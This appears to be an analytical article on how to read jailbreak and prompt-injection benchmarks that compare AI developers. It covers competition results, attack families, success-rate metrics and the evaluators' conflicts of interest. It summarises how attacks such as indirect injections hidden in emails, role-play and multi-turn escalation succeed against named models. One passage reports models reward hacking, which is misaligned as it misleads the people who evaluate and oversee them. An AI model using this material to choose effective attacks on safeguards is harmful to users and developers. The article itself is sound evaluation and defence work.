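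The strongest evidence for the claim is the 30-fold gap between subjects within one model. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment on what a targeted safeguard can achieve, because the company, its culture and the model's general capability are the same on both sides. Davies attributes the gap to dedicated investment in a subset of harmful requests.

This comparison is an imperfect experiment because some subjects are easier to defend than others. The institute points out that blocking a category with few legitimate uses affects ordinary users less. Even if effort produced the whole gap within this model, that would show only that effort could produce a gap that large, not that it produced the gap between developers.

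The second part of the institute's explanation, about deployment decisions, limits what a low score can show. Suppose a company has built an excellent biology classifier but runs it only on its flagship model. A specialist may then jailbreak the company's cheaper model in minutes. The company has saved computing power on that product, so its safety investment there is lower. But the result is weak evidence of how much the company spent on research, or of whether it could protect the cheaper model if it wanted to.

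Some of the effort also came from the institute. Davies says that his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its "constitutional classifiers", one of the company's monitoring systems. In both cases the team found and reported attacks and helped to fix them. A developer without such an arrangement would have to hire comparable experts or do without. Cooperation is a form of investment because it takes staff time and a willingness to hear bad news, but a company's own budget wouldn't include all the work behind its score.

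The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its times don't describe the flagships on FAR.AI's leaderboard and may not hold for today's products.

### Government tests that name developers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the developers it compares. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

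Unlike AISI's tests, this test measures how often a known technique succeeds and doesn't count specialists' hours. The gap is too wide to be explained by ordinary grading errors, but the 8% combines results for OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it can't be used to rank the two companies.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a newer Chinese model, explains its method in more detail. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and used the most effective one for each model. This is fairer than using the same jailbreak on every model, since it may happen to work especially well on one of them. It also resembles what an attacker with a list of known jailbreaks would do.

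CAISI tested the models with different safeguards, though. It tested the US models through hosted services with their public safeguards on, including any classifiers. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without additional safeguards, as a business hosting them itself might do. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services could give different results. The comparison therefore helps someone choosing between a hosted US model and a self-hosted Chinese one, but it doesn't show what Z.ai does to protect its own service.

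GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required a working software exploit and had no overtly malicious framing. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. A reader who saw only the jailbreak test would think much better of Z.ai's safeguards than one who saw the exploit tasks.

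### Breaks per attempt in public competitions

AISI's specialists are a small team with a shared set of methods. Public competitions bring in hundreds or thousands of people, who are likely to try attacks that one team wouldn't think of.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition that Gray Swan AI ran with AISI in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools and a set of rules. In one scenario, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and the attacker had to make it disclose another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people took part, and they succeeded against every model on every type of behaviour the organisers had targeted. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives attack success rates from 1.5% to 6.7% for individual models, with Anthropic's Claude models the most robust.

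Gray Swan held another competition with a narrower task, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without the user noticing. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

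| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Direct attacks and indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection only |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Success rates of individual models | 1.5–6.7% | 0.5–8.5% |

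In the 2025 competition, only the direct attacks could be jailbreaks in the usual sense, and in those the attacker was often trying to break a rule of the simulated job, not one of the developer's general policies. The 2025 paper reports that direct attacks succeeded less often than indirect ones, 5.7% of the time compared with 27.1%, with an overall rate of 12.7%.

That 12.7% can't be an average of the models' rates, which lie between 1.5% and 6.7%. It also doesn't match the totals, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The higher figures probably count only the attempts that participants submitted for judging. In the 2026 competition, participants could chat with a model freely and then submit the conversations that looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Comparing one competition's rate per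 submission with the other's rate per attempt would therefore suggest a fourfold change, even though the rate per attempt was almost the same in both.

### How participants affect a competition score

In the 2026 competition, a few people wrote the most widely effective attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and each of the four that worked in the most scenarios was written entirely by a single participant. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers link sudden rises in the number of breaks for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates like these. Without those few participants, both models might have looked noticeably safer.

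For the same reason, the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The success rate in scenarios where agents used tools was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would make sense if the attempts were independent, but 464 people made all of them, many reused their own ideas, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another. The intervals don't reflect how much the rate would change with a different group of people.

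Prizes also affect the scores. In the 2025 competition, participants earned money for the total number of breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. A prize for the total encourages people to reuse a working attack on a weak model, which raises that model's rate of successful attacks. A prize for the first break draws people to models that nobody has broken yet, where most attempts will fail. The measured gap between two models could therefore be larger than it would be if attackers only wanted the information.

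To keep attention even across models, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names so that a company's reputation couldn't guide the attackers, and showed the models in a different order to each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and those that faced more people didn't have clearly higher attack success rates. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to have produced the ranking, though the best attackers may have spent more time on some models than others, which these counts wouldn't show.

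OpenAI's o3 was added to the 2025 competition late, after participants had practiced on the other models, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, according to the paper. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

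The size of the gap between models depends on how successes are counted. Per attempt, participants succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. But they broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results and Claude in 13, less than a threefold difference. Gemini was also unusually weak when it operated a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Without those scenarios, it would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

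As a partial check, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, so that each faced nearly the same test regardless of who had attacked it during the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 still did best, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer last, because Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse. The top of the ranking is therefore more reliable than the order of the weaker models.

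The repeat test has its own bias, which widens the gap between the models. It used attacks that had succeeded against the same models, and the researchers didn't remove a model's own attacks when they tested it again. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had come from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, so the weaker models faced many more attacks that had already worked on them.

### The weak link between capability and robustness

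AISI compared models' resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition with their scores on the GPQA science questions and found only a weak link between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097). A straight-line fit based on GPQA scores accounts for about a tenth of the differences in robustness.

Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same relationship in the later competition. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, as measured by GPQA scores (r = −0.31, r² = 0.096), but the correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3).

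With so few models, such an estimate is very uncertain. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation is to transform it first:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

The competition didn't find a strong link between capability and robustness, but its results can't exclude one. For r = −0.31 and n = 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. Capability would account for more than half of the variance in robustness at the lower limit, while more capable models would be slightly easier to break at the upper limit. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the models as independent although several come from the same developer.

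Comparisons between individual models show more clearly than the correlation does that capability alone doesn't determine robustness. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and much more capable, but wasn't proportionally more robust. In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores of around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi.

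Among the Claude models, attack success rates fell as capability increased, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Greater capability could explain this, but Anthropic may also have put more safety work into its larger models.

AISI and Davies both use the R² result to argue that effort matters more than capability. But the attacks came from a competition about agents with simulated tools and were largely prompt injections, while AISI's claim concerns safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A weak link between capability and robustness in one area makes a weak link in the other more plausible, but doesn't establish it.

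Ruling out capability also doesn't leave investment as the only explanation, because the remaining nine-tenths includes everything else that differs between models. Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to the model family and its "training recipe". A good recipe may come from years of expensive work or from a cheap idea that happened to work well. The difference between o3-mini and o4-mini also counts against treating robustness as a property of a company, since OpenAI made both.

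GPQA may soon be of little use for such comparisons. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, all five models, from GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.5, scored between 90% and 96% on its hardest subset. Capability scores that vary this little can't account for much of the variation in anything else, so a low R² among current flagships would be weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

### One developer, several ranks

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. Google ranks near the top on one of these benchmarks and near the bottom on another.

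iAfrica reports that Google had the two models most resistant to indirect prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because these rates allow 15 attacks, they aren't comparable to the per-attempt rates from the competitions.

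Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

The two Google results are for different models, so they don't show that one model is safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Gemini 4 Argon might also do well on reward hacking. The contrast still matters for judging the company, because an article could present Google as the safety leader by citing only the first benchmark, or as careless by citing only the second. Neither benchmark measures jailbreaks. Reward hacking doesn't involve an attacker, so good classifiers would do little to prevent it.

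SpaceXAI's results show a similar contrast in the tests that do involve attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their attacks again, Grok 4 was in the most robust group, along with the Claude and GPT models. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, a later version, Grok 4.5, had the most universal jailbreaks of the four flagships. A simpler explanation than worse safeguards is that resisting hidden instructions and refusing a malicious user take different kinds of work, though the safeguards may have become worse between versions.

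A developer's rank can also change quickly on the same type of problem. Attackers had their highest success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 injection competition. In the repeat test, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against that model and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By the end of the year, Google had the two best scores for indirect prompt injection on Gray Swan's tracker. The tests aren't directly comparable, but an old ranking is a poor guide to a company's current models.

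### The evaluators' own interests

Gray Swan earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In a press release about its latest funding round, Gray Swan (2026) describes itself as "used by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Meta" and says 11 recent system cards cite its work. It sells an automated attack tool called Shade and a monitoring product called Cygnal, and trains both on attacks from its public competitions.

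These ties give Gray Swan two incentives. One is to please the AI developers that are its customers, which could bias a ranking towards particular companies. The other is to show that AI agents in general are vulnerable, because businesses that worry about this may buy Cygnal. The second incentive could make all the results look more alarming without changing the order of the companies.

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. That commitment is useful for the tracker, but AI companies sponsored both competitions. The sponsors in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, AI companies also helped design the scenarios, and the paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

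Even a fair evaluator can give its customers an advantage, because they can practise on its tests. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from Shade and from the benchmark built on the 2025 competition, while OpenAI used an internal test for GPT-5.5. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks on their own models. A developer that trains against Gray Swan's attacks will probably do better on Gray Swan's tests than an equally careful developer that trains against other attacks.

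The results don't follow the commercial ties closely. Amazon helped design the 2026 scenarios, yet its Nova models were among the more vulnerable. Nvidia developed 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan, and an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection. Google, which isn't among the customers named in the press release, came first. OpenAI and Anthropic are customers and often do well, but they also did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which uses different attacks and graders.

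Government evaluators have interests too. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the DeepSeek results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". CAISI's choice of which developers to compare was therefore partly political. That doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it is a reason to check the test conditions before repeating it. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 was more balanced, and found that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

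AISI depends on developers' cooperation. They give it access and it helps them fix their safeguards, which would be harder if it published a ranking that embarrassed them. Withholding developers' names may be a reasonable way to keep that access, but it means the public has to trust the institute's claim that effort explains the gaps between them.

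## Checking which attacks were used

Equally skilled attackers can produce different rankings if they use different attacks. A model that resists role-play may give way to an encoded request, while its rival does the opposite. The choice of attacks can therefore create a gap between two developers, hide one or reverse it. A reader can check for this in four steps:

1. List the families of attack in the test and count the attacks in each.
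2. Find out which models the attackers developed or selected the attacks on.
3. Check whether the attacks change in response to the target's answers.
4. See whether the developers stay in the same order when the family of attack changes, both within the test and in other tests.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. Both researchers work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 2,006 prompts and counted each prompt as one attempt. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt its messages during the conversation. That test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

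Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The table ranks nine of the models, with 1 as the most robust.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn ASR | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 1 | 11.16% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 2 | 24.68% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 3 | 23.50% | 3 |
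| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 4 | 73.35% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 5 | 43.47% | 7 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 6 | 7.89% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 7 | 88.30% | 9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 8 | 28.87% | 5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 9 | 30.85% | 6 |

The other four Claude models had single-turn rates of at most 3.64% and multi-turn rates between 12.97% and 16.20%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, OpenAI's smaller models, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 13%.

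A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to any of the Nova models. The multi-turn results point the other way, because Gemini's rate rose from 18% to 73% while the rates of all three Nova models fell. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks:

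ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 72)/(9 × 80) = 0.4

So for these nine models, the single-turn ranking is only a rough guide to the multi-turn one.

Some differences in rank are too small to matter. Nova 2 Lite came first in the multi-turn test, 3.3 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. With about 466 attacks on each model, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to 7 points, so the two could be equally robust. The true interval is wider, because attacks within one conversation aren't independent. But Gemini's fall from fourth to eighth is far too large to be sampling error.

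The Nova results also suggest that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who has a whole conversation can open with the best single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make a model harder to break. If the Nova models did better in conversations, the multi-turn test probably used other requests, used weaker opening messages, or counted successes differently. The same differences could account for part of Gemini's rise. Conley and Chang describe the study as comparative rather than causal. They also chose many of the prompts for their high success rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users succeed.

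Changing the family of attack affected the average success rate less than changing the test did. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. Across all models, the success rate was highest for role-play (29.89%) and lowest for gradual escalation (20.04%). Within each family, though, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang take these wide gaps as a reason for developers to publish results by family. That would help, but the gaps don't show that the models rank differently from one family to another. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly in all five, and one such model is enough to produce a wide gap in each.

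### One setting on one model

The two Grok entries in the table are the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the model's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98%. Under multi-turn attacks, Grok did much better than Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning on but came last with it off.

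SpaceXAI, which Conley and Chang call xAI, had spent the same amount on safety in both cases. A 45-point gap between two developers could therefore come from a setting the tester chose, perhaps without thinking about safety. The company still bears some responsibility for the weaker result, since it offers the model in that mode.

This also undermines a claim about culture in Cisco's blog post on the study. Cisco says that models whose ASR rose more between the single-turn and multi-turn tests tended to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, and that smaller rises were more common among companies that emphasise safety. But Grok's rise was 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on, and SpaceXAI's public statements can't explain that difference. OpenAI's models also vary, with a rise of 22 points for GPT-5.4 and less than 15 for its Mini and Nano versions. Cisco doesn't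 explain how it judged the companies' communications, and five developers are too few to establish a pattern.

Cisco benefits commercially when models in general look vulnerable. Its blog post concludes that businesses need protection outside the model and mentions Cisco AI Defense, a product that provides it. Cisco therefore has little reason to favour one developer over another, so its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the post's alarming tone than to doubt its ranking of the models.

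### What an average over attacks hides

Cisco's two tests combine many attacks into one rate per model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for 30 published attacks, each run on the same ten models with the same grader. The researchers built a system of AI agents that turns a jailbreak paper into working code in 28 minutes on average.

GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked on it and the most successful one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked about three times as robust, with an average of 9.13%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. Without those two, its average would be about 5%.

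The average success rate doesn't matter to an attacker who can find the attack that works. Measured by the most successful attack on each model, GPT-5.1 (94%) and GPT-OSS-120B (82%) are almost equally vulnerable. CAISI used this measure in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The average better predicts what happens when an attacker picks a method at random or knows only a few.

An average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers include. Eleven of the 30 attacks disguise the request, and three put it into a formal structure such as code. The formal attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 much more often (65.2% on average) than the disguised ones (26.0%). If the suite had contained eleven formal attacks and three disguised ones, with the same success rates, GPT-5.1's overall average would have been about 40% instead of 29.5%, without any change in OpenAI's safeguards.

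*Jailbreak Foundry* also reports that whether GPT-4 or the much newer GPT-5.1 was more robust depended on the type of attack. Five of the attacks generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best, and these succeeded slightly less often against GPT-4 (45.0%) than against GPT-5.1 (50.9%). Six others revise the prompt using the model's answers, and these succeeded far more often against GPT-4 (71.5%) than against GPT-5.1 (26.8%).

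However, the reversal depends heavily on two of the five attacks in the first group, which are variants of one method. They succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% and 90% of the time, while the other three averaged about 23.5%. A reader who counts the attacks in each family should therefore also check whether several of them use the same method.

Two studies can implement the same named attack differently. Fang and colleagues had agents rebuild five of the attacks from the papers alone, and these versions succeeded 66.5% of the time on average. When the agents could also consult the inventors' code, the average rose to 86.3%, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points, and by 20 at most. Because these errors went in both directions, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher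 on average. Small differences between models tested in separate studies may therefore reflect only how researchers programmed the attack.

### Which models the attacks came from

Suppose models A and B are equally robust, but researchers develop attacks by testing them on A and publish only those that work. Every published attack will have worked on A, but only some will also work on B, so a test built from them will make A look less robust.

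This may have hurt GPT-4o's results. In the test by Fang and colleagues, attacks succeeded against it 74.5% of the time on average, the second-highest rate among the models whose averages they discuss. For 19 of the 30 attacks, they tried to reproduce success rates that the original paper had reported on GPT-4o, and most of those rates were above 80%. These reports don't prove that the attacks were developed on GPT-4o, because Fang and colleagues chose the most recent GPT model covered by each paper's main results. Readers have to check the original paper to find out which model an attack was developed on.

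GPT-4o looked much better in a ranking that used attacks from another source. Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays researchers who report jailbreaks. *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) ranked GPT-4o the third most secure model because only 28 of more than 450 attacks (about 6%) worked on it. Both the way 0DIN counts successes and the source of the attacks may help explain the difference from 74.5%. 0DIN tries every submission on all the models it covers and pays if at least one of them scores 70% or more, so an attack could enter the collection without ever working on GPT-4o.

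0DIN's rule creates its own bias. If researchers look for the easiest model to break, the collection will fill up with attacks on that model. A developer could then look worse because its models attract more bounty hunters.

### GPT-5.6 at 36% and at zero

On 26 July 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* listed GPT-5.6 as the third most vulnerable model, with 617 of 1,697 attacks (36%) succeeding, which suggests poor safeguards. Three days later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, a result that suggests its safeguards are among the best available.

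The two organisations may not have tested the same model. 0DIN names its model only as GPT-5.6, which could mean Sol or another version. Even if the model was the same, both figures could be correct, because 0DIN counts how many of its attacks work, while FAR.AI counts how many attacks work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. If every attack worked on 36% of requests, a tester who counted successful attempts would report 36%, but FAR.AI would report zero.

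The attacks may also differ in subject. FAR.AI used only requests about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. 0DIN doesn't break its ranking down by subject, and if many of its attacks ask for something less dangerous, they may face weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that one model could take 30 times as long to break with biology requests as with other harmful requests.

FAR.AI's zero is more relevant to judging the risk of a serious weapons project, while 0DIN's 36% is a better warning for a business that a single bad answer could embarrass.

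The 0DIN table also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 resisted attacks better or worse than GPT-5.4, although 36% of attacks succeeded against each. GPT-5.4 faced 1,385 attacks, 312 fewer than GPT-5.6. If GPT-5.6 faced the same 1,385 plus 312 new ones, the success rate of the shared attacks against it could be between 22% and 45%, depending on how many of the new ones worked.

The ranking also changes quickly. GPT-5.6 wasn't among 0DIN's five most vulnerable models on 21 July. It later entered the top five but had left by 10 September, when the fifth-placed model had a rate of just 14%. The average for all models had fallen from 18.0% in late July to 7.2%, according to 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*. Two Llama 4 models and GPT-5.2 were no longer near the top, though their July scores would have kept them there. 0DIN must have removed these models or scored them again, so the lower average isn't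 good evidence that the industry became safer. Anyone who quotes the ranking should give the date.

### Attacks that adapt

0DIN uses static attacks, with an automated scanner running the same stored jailbreaks on every model. A developer can therefore improve its score by blocking those particular attacks, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that resisted static ones. This makes a good score on a static test much weaker evidence of strong safeguards than a bad score, which is strong evidence that the safeguards are weak.

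Static tests may also measure general capability. Conley and Chang cite an analysis of safety benchmarks by Ren and colleagues, which found that more capable models tend to be more robust to static attacks, but that capability has relatively little correlation with robustness to attacks that change. Cisco's own multi-turn results fit this finding, with GPT-5.4 doing worse than its smaller Mini and Nano versions and Claude Opus 4.6 doing slightly worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

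A reader has to check separately whether an attack is multi-turn and whether it is adaptive, meaning that it uses the target's answers to improve the attack. An attacker can send a fixed series of messages regardless of the answers, or keep rewriting a single prompt until it works. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues class six attacks as adaptive, and four of those are single-turn. Only two of the five multi-turn attacks are adaptive.

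Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". One of its main criticisms is of tests that use single prompts. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes an example in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

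Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and counting the conversation as a failure if the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Cisco instead measures the share of individual attacks that succeed, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.68% of the time. If conversations were equally long and the successes were concentrated in as few of them as possible, GPT-5.4 would fail about 25% of conversations under Anthropic's rule. If the successes were spread evenly, it would fail all of them, because 4.8 × 24.68% is about 1.2 successes per conversation. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives between 11% and 54%. The ranges overlap, so counting failed conversations instead of successful attacks could reverse the order of the two models.

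When an AI simulates the user, each developer's model faces a different conversation, and one model may get an easier conversation by luck. The AI that plays the user may also be better at manipulating some models than others. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by repeating the conversations many times, but to find out whether the simulated user gives one developer an advantage, they would need to repeat the test with a different AI playing the user.

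Anthropic also has an interest in how others test its models, which do relatively well in Cisco's multi-turn test. Anthropic's argument is still sound, and Cisco's results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 support it.

### Developers' own scores

Developers choose which attacks to use when they test their own models and publish the scores. OpenAI could honestly report that GPT-5.4 fails less than 3% of the time if it ran a test like Cisco's single-turn test, or about 25% of the time if it ran one like Cisco's multi-turn test. Two developers' self-reported scores are therefore comparable only if they used the same attacks, requests and grader.

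Business Standard lists two of Anthropic's concerns that also apply when a developer uses its own test. A model may recognise test questions that were in its training data, and AI graders can favour models from the company that made the graders. Both problems would usually make the developer's own models look safer.

Developers sometimes publish unfavourable scores for their own models, though. OpenAI reported a refusal rate of only 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers.

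According to OpenAI, in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests, including tests of jailbreaking, on the other's public models. In exchanges like this, if each company's models do best on its own tests, familiarity with the attacks is a likely explanation. If one company's models do better on both sets of tests, its lead is harder to dismiss.

### Whether the order survives a change of attacks

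The last step is to compare tests that use different attacks, which the table below does for the four developers with models in all three sources. For 0DIN, the table uses the most vulnerable model listed for each company on 10 September 2026.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single-turn ASR | Claude Opus 4.5: 2% | GPT-5.4: 3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 18% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 24–34% |
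| Cisco, multi-turn ASR | Claude Opus 4.5: 11% | GPT-5.4: 25% | Gemini 3 Pro: 73% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 43–88% |
| 0DIN, share of stored attacks that worked | Claude Haiku 4.5: 14% | GPT-5.4: 36% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 18% | Grok 4.20: 34% |
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Claude Fable 5: 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 | Grok 4.5: 63 |

Anthropic ranks first or ties for first in every row, so the choice of attacks probably doesn't explain its position. OpenAI's lead over Google and SpaceXAI is less certain. It is large in Cisco's and FAR.AI's tests but disappears in 0DIN's, where 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 465 of 1,385 succeeded against Grok 4.20, a difference small enough to be chance. Google did better than SpaceXAI in three of the rows, but in Cisco's multi-turn test their order depends on whether Grok's reasoning is turned on.

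Cisco and 0DIN both report results for GPT-5.4. Its ASR was 2.74% on Cisco's single prompts and 36% on 0DIN's stored attacks, a thirteenfold difference for the same model. A single set of attacks is therefore not enough to show that a company has neglected safety, even if its model's ASR is thirteen times that of another company's model.

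## Matching models by age, tier and settings

Readers use jailbreak tests of individual models to draw conclusions about companies, but each company sells several models at once, in several modes, and replaces them often.

To tell a difference between companies from a difference between the models a tester happened to pick, a reader needs models that match in four ways:

- They came out within a few months of each other.
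- They belong to the same product tier, so that a flagship faces a flagship and a cheap model faces a cheap one.
- They run at a similar reasoning level, with similar system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message).
- They have the same outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched on.

Few published comparisons meet all four conditions. A mismatched comparison can still be informative if the mismatch put the better-scoring model at a disadvantage, because it then can't explain why that model did better.

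### Release dates on FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested seven models in two rounds. They don't list release dates, but the test dates show roughly which models are newer. In the week of 29 June 2026, they tested the latest public model from each of four developers. In the week of 13 July, they tested newer models from three of those developers. Google's flagship hadn't changed, so the published leaderboard compares a Gemini model from the first round with rivals from the second.

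| Model | Round | Reasoning level | Answer limit (tokens) | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | second-highest | 8,192 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | June | second-highest | 8,192 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June | highest | 8,192 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.3 | June | highest | 8,192 | fewer than 63 | at least 10 |
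| Claude Fable 5 | July | medium, then high | 128,000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | medium, then high | 128,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | July | highest | 30,000 | 63 | 385 |

The June models make a fairer comparison than the leaderboard's line-up because all four were current in the same week. As on the leaderboard, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted the jailbreaks, while Google's and SpaceXAI's didn't.

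Age does not explain the split. The older Claude and GPT models had no universal jailbreaks, and Grok 4.5 did no better overall than Grok 4.3. With expert-built attacks, the number of universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had similar or larger numbers in the other four domains. It also had more universal jailbreaks in total under random attack.

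Seven models are still a small sample. Three of them had universal jailbreaks, and there are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven. In three of those 35 ways, each company's models either all fail or all hold. If the developer made no difference, a split like this would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Timm and colleagues' preliminary runs add a little more evidence, since attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an even older model.

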